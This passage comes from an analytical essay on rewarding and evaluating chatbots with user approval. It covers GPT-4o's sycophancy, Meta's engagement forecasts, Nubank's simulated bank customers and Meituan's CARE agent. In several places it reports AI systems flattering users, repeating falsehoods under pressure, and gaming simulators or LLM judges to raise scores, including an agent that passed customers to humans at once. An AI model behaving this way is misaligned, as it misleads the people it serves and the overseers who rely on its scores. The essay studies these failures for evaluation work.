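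A hypothetical example shows how a new signal can have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.5 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.6 points higher. With weights of 0.8 for the main reward and 0.2 for the thumbs signal, the honest reply leads by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28. With weights of 0.5 each, the flattering reply leads by 0.05. Only the weights have changed, and each reward could look reasonable when tested separately.

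*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the model's high-reward replies, even if the reward signal does not favour flattery in every conversation. For example, if 30% of all the model's replies flatter the user but 45% of the highest-scoring ones do, training on the highest-scoring replies will make flattery more common.

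OpenAI did not publish the weights or compare versions trained with and without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the failure was due to that signal. I think it probably contributed, but the evidence does not show that it would have caused the failure alone. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who called including thumbs-up data "at all" risky. OpenAI maintained that the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is a good reason to have people investigate the complaint, but a weaker reason to reward approval, since people can also dislike a correct reply.

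### What has changed since

After the withdrawal, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when A/B results were good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback", but did not specify whether thumbs ratings still entered the reward.

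Sycophancy appears to have decreased since then. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, gives OpenAI's measurements for GPT-5. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to below 6%. In early live use, excessive agreement fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

The problem still appears in research. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M contradicted chatbots several times and got them to repeat obvious falsehoods. The University of Cincinnati said AI companies had made substantial changes since the study.

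It is harder to find out how companies now use ratings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August, lists no separate test of sycophancy, and its section on training does not mention thumbs ratings. It includes a related test of emotional reliance, in which simulated users hold long conversations designed to provoke bad replies. The main new model's replies were acceptable 96.1% of the time, down from 98.9% for its predecessor. A similar test on self-harm showed a larger and statistically significant fall, from 96.7% to 90.1%.

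In live experiments, however, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies on either subject, and it is investigating the difference. The simulated users were designed to be difficult, so both results may be right. Looking for undesirable replies is a better use of a live experiment than counting how many users liked the model.

### A wrong prediction or a misleading reaction

Meta's predictor could fail by misjudging which replies get hearts. It could also judge this correctly and still be a poor guide, because people may send hearts to replies that do them little good. Let L be the reaction that real users actually give. In the earlier notation, the evaluation gap then has two parts:

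J(U,R) − J(U,R̂) = [J(U,R) − J(U,L)] + [J(U,L) − J(U,R̂)]

The last bracket is the error in predicting the reaction, and a better predictor makes it smaller. The bracket before it is the difference between the reaction and what the conversation was worth to the user. This difference would remain even if the predictor were perfect.

The repeated goodbyes probably come from a prediction error, since few people would send a heart to a chatbot that keeps trying to end the conversation. This is a guess, because Meta did not publish the reactions to those replies. A simple remedy would be to collect reactions to premature goodbyes and retrain the predictor on them.

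Retraining would help less with the rest of Meta's results, because the predictor was already mostly right. It forecast 33% more hearts at the higher weight, and users sent 28% more, even though the chatbot had been trained to raise the predictor's forecasts. Real users gave more hearts to a chatbot that Meta's own model rated as less helpful. If users send hearts to false answers because they cannot tell the answers are false, even a perfect predictor of hearts will score those answers highly.

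OpenAI's failure looks mostly like the second kind. The company did not describe how it turned thumbs ratings into a reward, so its posts do not show how accurate the signal was. But the people in the A/B test apparently liked the model, so a more accurate forecast of their approval would have supported the same decision.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, directly tested whether people approve of flattery that may harm them. In their live experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. A random half used a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as justified, and the rest used one instructed to treat them as unjustified.

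| Measure, on a 7-point scale | Difference with the agreeing chatbot |
|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 (9%) |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 (13%) |
| Belief that they had been right | +1.03 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants also trusted the agreeing chatbot more, and they called it fair or objective about as often as the other chatbot. Their approval therefore did not show that its advice was one-sided.

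The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary flattery, because the alternative was a chatbot told to find fault with the user, rather than a balanced one. Some participants may also have been right about their conflict, in which case the agreeing chatbot did them no harm. The experiment measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. Cheng and colleagues (2026) published a version in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and again found that a single conversation could make people less willing to take responsibility.

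### Why a short A/B test can miss the harm

An A/B test is a good way to find out whether users like a new chatbot, but if the chatbot was trained to be liked, the test measures the same thing that training rewarded, this time with real people. It can show that the training predicted approval incorrectly, but it provides no separate evidence that what users approve of is good for them. A company choosing between the chatbots in Cheng and colleagues' experiment by quality ratings or users' intentions to return would have released the one that agreed with users.

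Testing an update on more users would measure approval more precisely, but it would not reveal rare harm. Suppose an update raises the share of positive ratings from 70% to 74%, but one user in a thousand follows harmful advice from the updated chatbot. If those users are grateful at the time, they press thumbs-up and add to the apparent improvement. If they all press thumbs-down, they lower the share by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is much smaller than the overall gain.

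A rating given at the end of a chat also misses consequences that appear later. A person may give a high rating to advice to confront a relative and regret following it a week later, and a customer may thank an agent for a refund that never arrives. Han and colleagues found that much later signals, such as whether a user stays, are harder to predict from a single reply, which gives developers a practical reason to prefer immediate reactions.

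OpenAI recognised the fault in GPT-4o within two days of the full release, so a lack of time was not the only reason the earlier A/B test missed it. After the release, more people were using the model, and they could publish absurd replies for employees to read. The small A/B test had reduced many conversations to a few averages. Reading a sample of replies for flattery during that test might have exposed the fault earlier.

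Companies can also select for approval without using it as a reward. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that choosing updates by A/B test implicitly optimises for keeping users. A company that always releases the version people return to most will gradually favour whatever brings them back, even if it removes thumbs ratings from training.

Measuring return visits over a longer period does not solve the problem. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked, but also that the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. People may come back because the advice was useful or because they enjoy being agreed with. To distinguish between these reasons, a company would have to ask users some weeks later what they did with the advice and how it turned out.

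## A predictor of user engagement checked against 27 live experiments

Return visits appeal to developers partly because software records them automatically. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), which concerns a mental-health chatbot called Ash, gives this as a reason to predict return visits instead of changes in symptoms. Symptom questionnaires burden users, and many people stop filling them in.

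In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta (2026) present a system they built to forecast how a new version of an AI assistant will affect engagement. They compared its forecasts with the results of 27 A/B tests, which contained 489 comparisons between a new version and the one it might replace. Each test takes seven days and Meta has more candidates than it can test, so staff use the forecasts to help decide which system prompts and checkpoints (saved stages of a model in training) to test live. Meta does not use the forecasts as a reward, but they depend on the kind of satisfaction predictor that other developers do use as a reward in training.

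### From one user's return to a forecast

The predictor is a language model trained on logged conversations to estimate the probability that a user will start another session within six hours of the current one ending.

Each version of the assistant then writes the next reply in the same 4,832 cases, each of which is the start of a real conversation, up to one of the user's messages. For each reply, the predictor estimates the chance that the user will return. The raw score is the new version's average estimate minus the current version's.

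The raw score is not yet a forecast, because it concerns returns within six hours, while the A/B test measures engagement over seven days. A calibration step converts one into the other with a weighted sum:

predicted effect = d × (β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃ + β₄z₄)

The four z's are known before the live test. One is the raw score. Another is the tier term, which records whether the new version's model is in a higher capability tier than the current version's, a lower one or the same one. Li and colleagues keep the other two confidential, though their supplement mentions formatting and output length. The factor d adjusts for the length of the test. The researchers tried 32 versions of this formula on past experiments, fitted the weights β, and froze the fitted formula before the later tests began. They call the calibrated forecast the composite.

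### Wrong-direction calls

Forecasts and live results are both uncertain, so each has a 95% interval. The researchers computed the forecast's interval by resampling the cases 10,000 times. This interval accounts for which cases happened to be in the set, but not for other uncertainty, such as errors in the weights. The system reports an improvement if the whole interval is above zero, a decline if the whole interval is below zero, and neither if the interval includes zero.

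A forecast is a wrong-direction call when its interval lies entirely on one side of zero and the live result's interval lies entirely on the other. For example, a forecast of +0.2 to +0.8 is a wrong-direction call if the live result is −1.5 to −0.5. If the live interval includes zero, the forecast still counts as an error, but a milder one, because the test could not establish a direction.

The main measure, F1, penalises both mistaken calls and missed effects:

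F1 = 2 × correct calls ÷ (calls made + clear live effects)

The first 286 comparisons include data from the system's development. On these, the raw score predicted the wrong direction eight times and the composite twice. The other 203 come from two later groups of experiments, for which the researchers completed every forecast before users saw the new versions.

| Later cohort | Forecast | Calls | Correct | Wrong direction | F1 |
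|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 90 comparisons | Raw score | 32 | 0 | 22 | 0% |
| First, 90 comparisons | Composite | 34 | 22 | 0 | 77.2% |
| Second, 113 comparisons | Raw score | 72 | 24 | 31 | 34.3% |
| Second, 113 comparisons | Composite | 75 | 58 | 0 | 81.1% |

The first cohort had 22 comparisons between models of different tiers. The raw score predicted the wrong direction in all 22, while the composite got them all right. In the second cohort, all 31 of the raw score's wrong-direction predictions were again between tiers. The composite was right in 33 of the 35 cross-tier comparisons in that cohort.

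The 53 mistakes are not all independent, because several new versions in one experiment can share a control group. But they occurred in 11 of the 13 experiments, so one odd experiment cannot explain them. One weakness is that Li and colleagues decided to split the results by tier only after they knew the outcomes.

Meta also had five other systems for judging versions before a live test, a mix of LLM judges and rule-based checks. On a separate set of 157 comparisons, the best of them reached an F1 of 46.7%, against 55.0% for the raw score and 72.4% for the composite. The raw score's lead over the best alternative could be due to chance, so without calibration, learning from real users' behaviour did not make the predictor clearly better than the other systems. The figures for two of the five are approximate because the researchers recovered them from screenshots.

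### What the tier term corrects

In all 22 comparisons between tiers in the first cohort, the raw score predicted an increase in engagement, but live engagement fell. The tier term shifted each forecast in the opposite direction by a fixed 2.63 on the forecast's scale, enough to reverse it. All 22 forecasts were wrong again when the researchers removed the tier term, and all 22 were right when they used it alone with the composite's intervals, so the predictor did not help get the direction right in these comparisons.

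The tier term would not have been a usable forecast by itself, because its contribution of 2.63 would always have been too small for a call with an interval of ±3.19, estimated from earlier tests. The predictor had also been more useful on 84 earlier comparisons, where the tier term alone reached an F1 of 48.2%, the raw score alone 63.9%, and the two together 77.7%.

Li and colleagues do not explain why the predictor favoured versions that users engaged with less, or report whether those versions had the more capable models. One possible cause is that a scorer makes different errors on the two versions. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works through this case for LLM judges. Suppose 63% of the old version's replies are good and 65% of the new version's are. The judge passes 5% of bad replies from either version. It recognises 90% of the old version's good replies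 but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. The pass rates are then

old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

new version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

A real improvement of two points looks like a decline of a quarter of a point. Scoring more replies makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. Meta's predictor estimates returns instead of quality, but it could be wrong in the same way if it treated one tier's style as a sign of engagement.

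The raw score made calls in 64 of 75 earlier comparisons between tiers, and 57 of those calls were correct. But in the eight comparisons where it predicted the largest gains, it made seven calls, with none correct and six in the wrong direction. All 22 errors in the first later cohort were also in this range of high predicted gains. Training would push a policy towards this range, where the raw score was least reliable.

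### Versions of the same tier

The tier term is zero when both models belong to the same tier, so it cannot improve those forecasts. The second cohort had 78 such comparisons. Among them, the raw score produced no wrong-direction calls and reached an F1 of 63.0%, compared with 66.7% for the composite. The whole difference comes from the composite producing two more calls in total and two more correct calls. Across repeated resamples of whole experiments, the gain ranged from 0 to 11.1 points, so there may be no real gain.

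In the first cohort, only one of 68 comparisons within a tier had a clear live effect. The composite missed it and made calls on 12 others. Across both cohorts, 25 of its 54 calls within a tier matched a clear live effect. Some of the other 29 may have been in the right direction, but with a live effect too small for a seven-day test to detect.

The improvement from 34.3% to 81.1% therefore comes almost entirely from comparisons between tiers, but Meta mostly uses the forecasts to choose between checkpoints or prompts of one model. Schultzberg warns more generally against pooling different kinds of change. In an example he constructs, a score has no relation to live effects within either of two groups, but pooling the groups gives a squared correlation of 0.81 because their averages differ.

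### How far to continue a conversation

Each of these forecasts scores a single reply. Li and colleagues also tried continuing the conversations with a user simulator, as CollabLLM does, to catch effects that appear only later.

They used 130 comparisons from six experiments and 1,000 cases. An LLM judge had chosen the cases and cut each conversation where the next reply could make a large difference to the user. The assistant replied, the simulator wrote the user's next message, and so on for up to eight simulated turns. The predictor scored every reply, and the system averaged the scores. The last column of the table gives the share of the best-performing versions that the forecast placed at the top, with some allowance for near-ties.

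| Simulated user turns | F1 | Best versions identified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| 1 | 79.4% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 79.2% | 72.2% |
| 3 | 81.9% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 94.4% |
| 8 | 76.2% | 77.8% |

Simulating a few turns also seemed a better use of the predictor than scoring more cases. Continuing 250 conversations for three turns gave an F1 of 79.8% and took a fifth as many predictions as scoring 5,000 cases once, which gave 77.6%. That count excludes the computation needed to run the simulator.

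The researchers found the best depth on the same data they used to measure the gain, which tends to exaggerate it. For F1, the best depth also varied between one and four turns depending on the number of cases. On a broader sample of 218 comparisons from 11 experiments, three simulated turns raised F1 by 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to +23.7. That leaves it unresolved whether simulation helps at all. (These figures follow a different counting rule from the cohort results, so the 81.9% is not comparable with the composite's 81.1%.)

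The decline at eight turns probably comes partly from the simulator. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared simulated conversations with about 1,000 real ones and found that simulated users struggled to reproduce the communication problems that real users introduce. The score depends more on the simulated user's behavior as the conversation gets longer. When Li and colleagues scored only the last reply instead of the average, F1 was 83.5% at three turns and 57.5% at eight, which fits this explanation. But long conversations also exceeded the system's length limit more often and dropped out, so the tests with more turns covered fewer cases.

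Simulating continuations did not fix the sign errors. In the first later cohort, the raw score with simulated continuations of 1,000 cases produced 25 calls, none correct and seven in the wrong direction. Without continuations, the corresponding set of cases produced nine calls, none correct and three in the wrong direction. There were fewer calls in the wrong direction than with the full set of cases, mainly because there were fewer calls overall.

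### Why a good forecast could be a bad reward

Training on the raw score would reinforce whatever raised it, including the qualities that caused its errors between tiers. The composite looks safer because it made no wrong-direction calls in either later cohort, but its main correction, the tier term, would have no effect in training. GRPO compares replies written by the same model, so the tier term is the same for all of them. If two replies have raw scores of 0.6 and 0.4, subtracting 2.63 from both gives −2.03 and −2.23. The difference is still 0.2, and the advantages are +1 and −1 with or without the tier term. Only the raw score and the two confidential features could distinguish the replies. If one of those features is formatting, the policy might learn to add or remove bullet points.

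Training also has no way to abstain, because GRPO turns every difference in reward into an advantage, however uncertain the difference is. On the first 286 comparisons, the raw score predicted the wrong direction eight times when it could abstain and 18 times when it had to pick a direction every time.

Calibration also depends on new versions resembling old ones. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, set out two conditions for using a model's predictions in place of people's responses. The prediction must capture everything about the change that affects people's behaviour, and the relationship between prediction and behaviour must be the same as in the data used for calibration. In their test on news headlines, a language model's raw predictions recovered 39% of the effect on real readers, and a flexible calibration closed the gap.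 But headlines resemble one another closely. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, an account of the same work, cautions that there is less reason to trust calibration the more a new version differs from past ones. This matters for a policy trained to raise the score, because the training moves it away from past versions.

Meta has seen a learned reward fail in this way. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a model that predicted which replies annotators would find more engaging. For version 12, the reward model for user traffic rated the new replies higher 70.7% of the time, the highest figure for any version after launch. In the live test, engagement depth (the amount of use among people who used the characters at all) fell by 2.9%.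 A second reward model, for internal conversations, had rated the new version higher only 43.7% of the time, so comparing the two results would have given a warning.

Meta afterwards treated a preference rate above 65% as a sign of overfitting. Seven of the eight versions it deployed after launch raised live engagement, which suggests a learned reward can be useful when each round of training is modest and followed by a live test. The reward model also needed fresh data. After training on comparisons up to November 2024, it picked the preferred reply in 54.6% of December's live-chat comparisons, little better than guessing. Adding December's data raised this to 66.9%.

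Nie and colleagues also tried predictors of users' behaviour, including one for whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, but judged them unsuitable as a direct reward. One problem was that users seldom press thumbs-up on a clarifying question but often do on the answer that follows, so a thumbs-up predictor favoured long answers over questions. Meta's earlier predictor of heart reactions had similarly favoured premature goodbyes. Meta used the predictors for thumbs-up and continuing only to help select replies for the model to imitate, which is a weaker form of optimisation than using them as a reward.

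If a company releases every version with a high enough forecast and runs live tests only on the uncertain ones, it never learns how the releases turned out, so it may also fail to notice when its forecasts stop working. Schultzberg recommends live-testing a random share of the versions with high forecasts anyway. The same precaution would suit training, where the highest-scoring policies most need checking.

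### A return can mean success or failure

Meta's audit tests only how well the forecasts predict engagement. As with heart reactions, even a perfect forecast would not show how valuable the conversation was to the user. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a user may return within six hours because the assistant was useful or because it was not, and they advise against using the forecasts to approve releases.

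In customer service, the two meanings can be opposites. Suppose an agent tells a customer that a missing refund will arrive by the afternoon, and the customer comes back five hours later because it has not. Meta's label counts this as a success because the customer returned within six hours. In Schultzberg's example of a support agent, the same return is a failure, because a problem counts as resolved only if the customer needs no human help and does not make contact again within seven days. A customer whose refund arrived and who did not write again would get the opposite labels. An agent rewarded on Meta's label would therefore gain from leaving the refund unresolved if the customer came back in time.

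## Simulated bank customers compared with live results at Nubank

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank with about 140 million customers, also chooses which versions of an agent to test live by scoring them offline, in conversations with simulated customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares these customers with real ones and reports two live tests that followed. The agents were general chat models. Staff revised their instructions and tools between versions, and did not use the simulated customers as a source of training reward. Two of the paper's 16 authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator, Snowglobe.

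### How a version earns a live test

The first agent in the study, Card Delivery, helps customers whose new bank card has not arrived. It can look up the delivery and order a replacement. Its successor, Card Management, handles a wider range of card requests and is the bank's busiest chat agent in Brazil.

Snowglobe needs a description of the agent and its tools, and can also use past conversations. It uses these to create simulated customers, each with a goal, a writing style and personal details such as an address. When the agent calls a tool, Snowglobe intercepts the call and generates a result that fits the customer's details and any earlier results. The agent can therefore handle a request to replace a card without touching the bank's systems. There is no database to check afterwards, so LLM judges score the conversations.

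For Card Delivery, the judges applied five pass-or-fail tests, such as whether the agent checked the delivery data and collected a complete address. In an earlier Nubank paper, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) had tuned the judges' instructions to match the majority view of three specialists. On conversations not used for tuning, the judges for four of the five tests agreed with the specialists 73% to 89% of the time.

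To screen a change, staff first decide what improvement it must produce. They then run the current and changed versions against the simulator with the same settings, and the same judges score both. If the change produces the required improvement, it can go to a live A/B test. Otherwise, staff reconsider or revise it.

### Choosing a version and training a policy

Choosing among a few versions gives much less opportunity to exploit a simulator than training does. Suppose one version in a hundred contains a trick that raises simulated scores without helping customers. The chance that at least one version contains such a trick is 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵) among five versions and 25% among 29.

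Training reinforces the tricks an agent finds. If a trick appears in 1% of practice conversations and each update raises its odds by 5%, it appears in 57% of conversations after 100 updates and in more than 99% after 200. An agent that almost never hacked the simulator at first can therefore end up doing so in nearly every conversation.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a formal limit for a related case, in which a program draws n replies from one model and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence, which measures how far the kept replies differ from the model's usual ones, is at most

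log n − (n − 1) ÷ n

The formula gives a distance of 0.81 for five replies and 2.40 for 29. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found in experiments that reinforcement learning moved a model much further than this kind of selection did. But Wahi points out that distance is an imperfect guide to harm, because selection can still pick a trick that the model already uses. The formula is also only an analogy for Nubank, whose staff write new versions deliberately instead of drawing them at random.

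Choosing the configuration with the best score makes it look better than it is, even if it didn't game the evaluation. When Nubank's researchers ran one unchanged configuration six times, its overall failure scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points. With that much noise, the best of 29 equally good configurations would appear about 4.5 points better than the average.

Nubank's staff also used simulated conversations to rewrite the winning version's instructions, which is a slow form of training. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised the share of explanations a judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, without making the system more precise at identifying defects. Nubank runs a live test after the screening, so a prompt like this would waste a test but would not look successful unless real customers also responded to it.

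### Wordier customers than real ones

Alcobaça and colleagues compared 4,000 real Card Delivery conversations with 1,000 simulated ones, divided equally among four versions of the agent that had served real customers.

| Customer's side of the conversation | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of words | 19 | 111 |
| At most 50 words | 89.0% | 22.4% |
| At least 200 words | 0.1% | 14.9% |
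| Median number of turns | 3 | 6 |
| At most two turns | 36.8% | 16.4% |

A quarter of the simulated conversations stopped at the eight-turn limit for customers, so some would have been longer. A version that handles terse messages badly could therefore do well in the simulation but disappoint the many customers who write only a few words.

Seven specialists then read 100 conversations with the most recent version, half of them simulated, without seeing the tool calls. They correctly identified 84% of the real conversations and 70% of the simulated ones, or 77% overall, compared with 50% for guessing.

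The researchers also converted each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. By this measure, the simulated conversations resembled real Card Delivery conversations more closely than a set of off-topic conversations did. This is a low standard, which a much simpler simulator also met.

### Four versions ranked

For screening, a simulator's ranking of the versions matters more than how its simulated customers write. The table shows the average share of the five tests that each version failed. In the last column, GPT-5.6 played the customer from a plain prompt, and a second copy of the model simulated the tool results.

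| Version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |
| Correlation with real scores | – | 0.74 | −0.09 |

Snowglobe correctly ranked version 4 best and version 2 worst, but swapped the other two. The plainly prompted simulator ranked version 4 worst. If Nubank had relied on that simulator, it might have withheld its best version from customers.

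Alcobaça and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Version 4 had new tools for retrieving and changing the customer's address, and the plain simulator had only an instruction to keep its invented tool results consistent. Version 4 may have scored lower because it relied most on those results, but this is a guess.

A strong language model was not enough to simulate online shoppers accurately either. *UserArena* (2026) used simulated shoppers to repeat a live A/B test of two ways of ranking products. The most accurate simulator reproduced 71% of the real effect, while two general GPT-6 models overestimated it.

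Snowglobe's correlation of 0.74 is weak evidence because it comes from only four versions. If simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely with four versions, so chance alone would produce 0.74 or more 13% of the time. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.77 to 0.99. The ranking is no more conclusive. Of the 24 possible orders, four match the real order at least as well as Snowglobe's did, so a random order would do as well one time in six.

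When the researchers repeatedly resampled the simulated conversations, version 4 came out best 97% of the time. The scores are therefore precise for these four versions, but even more conversations would not show whether Snowglobe would rank a fifth correctly. Li and colleagues, in contrast, could check Meta's engagement forecasts against 489 live comparisons.

In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) simulated customers' responses to 67 past marketing tests at a large online shop. The simulation got the direction of the effect right 70% of the time. Always predicting an improvement would have been right 57% of the time, and two runs of the same real test would agree only about 69% of the time, because most effects were small. Hut and Masoero therefore conclude that 70% accuracy on 67 tests is not clear evidence of any skill. The simulation also greatly exaggerated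 the size of the effects.

Snowglobe's correlation also tests only the behaviour gap, because the same judges scored the real and the simulated conversations. To examine the link between the judges' scores and satisfaction, Gupta and colleagues plotted failures against live customer ratings for 11 versions of Card Delivery. Versions with fewer failures had higher ratings. But the later versions had more tools and better instructions, which could improve both measures even if the judges were poor at telling two similar versions apart.

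### Two live measures that can part

Nubank's self-service rate is the share of sessions in which customers complete their request with the agent without asking for human support. Its transactional net promoter score comes from a survey that asks customers, right after the conversation, how likely they are to recommend the service. The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors. In the usual form of the survey, promoters answer 9 or 10 out of 10 and detractors answer 0 to 6.

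The two measures can move in opposite directions because Nubank calculates the promoter score separately for AI agents and human staff. Suppose an agent serves 80 customers with easy requests, who give it a score of 60, and 20 with hard requests, who give it −40. Its overall score is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (−40) = 40. If it passes the 20 hard requests straight to human staff, its score rises to 60 and its self-service rate falls, although its answers have not improved. Conversely, an agent that makes human help harder to reach can raise its self-service rate while annoying customers.

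### What happened in the live tests

Nubank used the simulated customers to help choose among five versions of Card Management. An LLM judge looked for unnecessary transfers to human staff, which directly affect self-service. The first version made them in 22.4% of simulated conversations. Three revisions did worse, at 28.8% to 34.0%, and the fifth version did best, at 16.0%. If each version had 250 conversations, as in the Card Delivery comparison, the fifth version's 6.4-point improvement over the first has a margin of error of about 7 points. The paper recommends reporting how well each new judge agrees with people, but gives no such figure for this one.

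The table shows the two live tests, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Live test | Self-service rate | Net promoter score |
|---|---|---|
| Card Management against Card Delivery | +4.90 (4.08 to 5.71) | +36.69 (32.81 to 40.57) |
| New model in Card Management | +8.82 (7.95 to 9.69) | −1.21 (−3.97 to 1.55) |

The 36.69-point gain is very large. Self-service also rose, so the agent did not achieve the gain simply by handing over more customers to humans. Gupta and colleagues report that Card Management scored only 1.1 points below Nubank's expert human staff.

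But the test does not isolate the value of simulation. Card Management replaced an agent with a narrower scope, and an agent that can do more will satisfy some customers whom the old one could not help or had to transfer. The first version of Card Management might have achieved much of the gain without any screening in simulation. A live test of that version against the fifth would have shown what the screening added. The paper also gives no live results for the three revisions that did worse in simulation, so it does not show whether they would have done worse with real customers.

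Development was 4.8 times faster per version for the second agent, Card Management, than for the first, Card Delivery. Ten versions of Card Delivery took 212 days, or 21.2 days each, while five versions of Card Management took 22 days, or 4.4 days each. Simulation probably explains only part of the speed-up, because the second agent reused prompts, tools and experience from the first. In *Simulation-Maxxing* (2026), a conference talk, Snowglobe's chief executive Shreya Rajpal and Nubank's Aman Gupta put the speed-up at 20 times.

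The second live test is easier to interpret because the agent kept the same job. Nubank wanted to replace GPT-5.2 with an open-weight model. It tested 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters. In simulation, Qwen3.5 left the request incomplete in 22.6% of conversations, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.2. But it failed the information retrieval test in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2. Staff reduced this weakness by revising the prompt before the live test. This is the study's strongest case for screening in simulation, because real customers would otherwise have encountered the fault.

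With real customers, self-service rose by 8.82 points and the slowest replies became about 25% faster. The promoter score did not change significantly, though the interval includes a fall of up to 4 points. A steady score is a good result because the agent was now handling customers who would previously have gone to human staff, probably including some with harder requests. The revised prompt went live together with the new model, so the test measures their combined effect.

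This kind of screening cannot find faults in the bank's own systems, such as a failed replacement order or an address change that is not saved, because its tool results are invented.

### CARE's loop of inspection, simulation and live comparison

Nubank uses its simulator to choose among versions of its agent that people write, while Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery service outside mainland China, uses simulation to check versions produced by training. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained its own 31-billion-parameter model, CARE-31B, to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in customer service in seven regions.

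The first version imitated past service conversations. It then served some real customers while a stronger outside model continuously inspected its conversations. In one confirmed failure, a customer asked about a dessert order and the agent looked up an order from a different restaurant. The customer corrected it, but the next order card still showed the wrong restaurant.

An independent review must confirm each failure, and a further step determines whether the model, a tool or a company rule was at fault. For the model's own mistakes, GPT-5.6 writes a correction to the first wrong decision. A frozen copy of CARE-31B is then given the diagnosis and the correction, and the model in training, which is given neither, learns to match the copy's token probabilities. The training examples therefore come from real conversations, and the simulator is used only for testing.

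Each new version faces the same 559 simulated cases. The simulated customer learns a fact, such as a recorded delivery, only when the agent mentions it or the app displays it, so it cannot give the answer away. A program tracks refunds and cancellations, and a promised refund counts only if the agent actually issued it. The inspection process then looks for other faults in the same conversations. The two results form a combined score:

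combined score = (simulation accuracy + 100 − percentage of faulty conversations) ÷ 2

A version can replace the current one only if its combined score is at least as high, a live comparison with GPT-5.4 supports the change, and a person approves it. The last column of the table gives the difference from GPT-5.4 in the share of rated conversations that received four or five stars.

| Version | Simulation accuracy | Faulty conversations | Combined score | Live satisfaction against GPT-5.4 |
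|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (imitation) | 93.00% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.57 |
| 1 | 93.12% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| 2 | 94.58% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| 3 | 95.30% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| 4 | 95.17% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| 5 | 94.10% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.73 |

Customers rated the last two versions of CARE-31B about as highly as GPT-5.4. Neither difference in ratings is statistically significant, and the published p-value for version 5 implies a range from about 3 points worse to 6 points better than GPT-5.4. CARE-31B's median reply was 27.7% faster, and completely replacing GPT-5.4 with it would cut the cost of each service order by 70.5%, not counting research and extra staff.

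The combined score only loosely tracked the live results. From version 0 to version 1 it rose by more than a point while the satisfaction gap widened by 3.5 points, though few customers left ratings in the early periods. Over all six versions, the published figures give a correlation of 0.71, but both measures improved with time, which may explain part of the correlation. Version 5 was the best of four training configurations tested on the same 559 cases, so its offline score is probably slightly too high.

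Simulation accuracy alone would have been misleading. Imitation raised it from 79.0% to 93.0%, but version 0 produced more faulty conversations than the untrained model, and real customers were less satisfied with it than with GPT-5.4. The inspection results could also be misleading. When the researchers tried another training method on the same corrections, the agent learned to hand customers to human staff in its first turn. It made so few decisions that only 1.88% of its conversations were faulty, fewer than for version 5, but its simulation accuracy was 15.1%.

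Jiang and colleagues chose not to use customer satisfaction as a training reward, although other researchers at Meituan had trained an agent on a simulated customer's rating. They argue that most real customers leave no rating, and that the ratings they do get also depend on the courier and the food. They also expect an agent trained on LLM judges' scores to learn to exploit them. Unlike Nubank, they have not yet measured how closely their simulated customers match real ones.

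## Service deployments where counted resolutions and customers' outcomes differed

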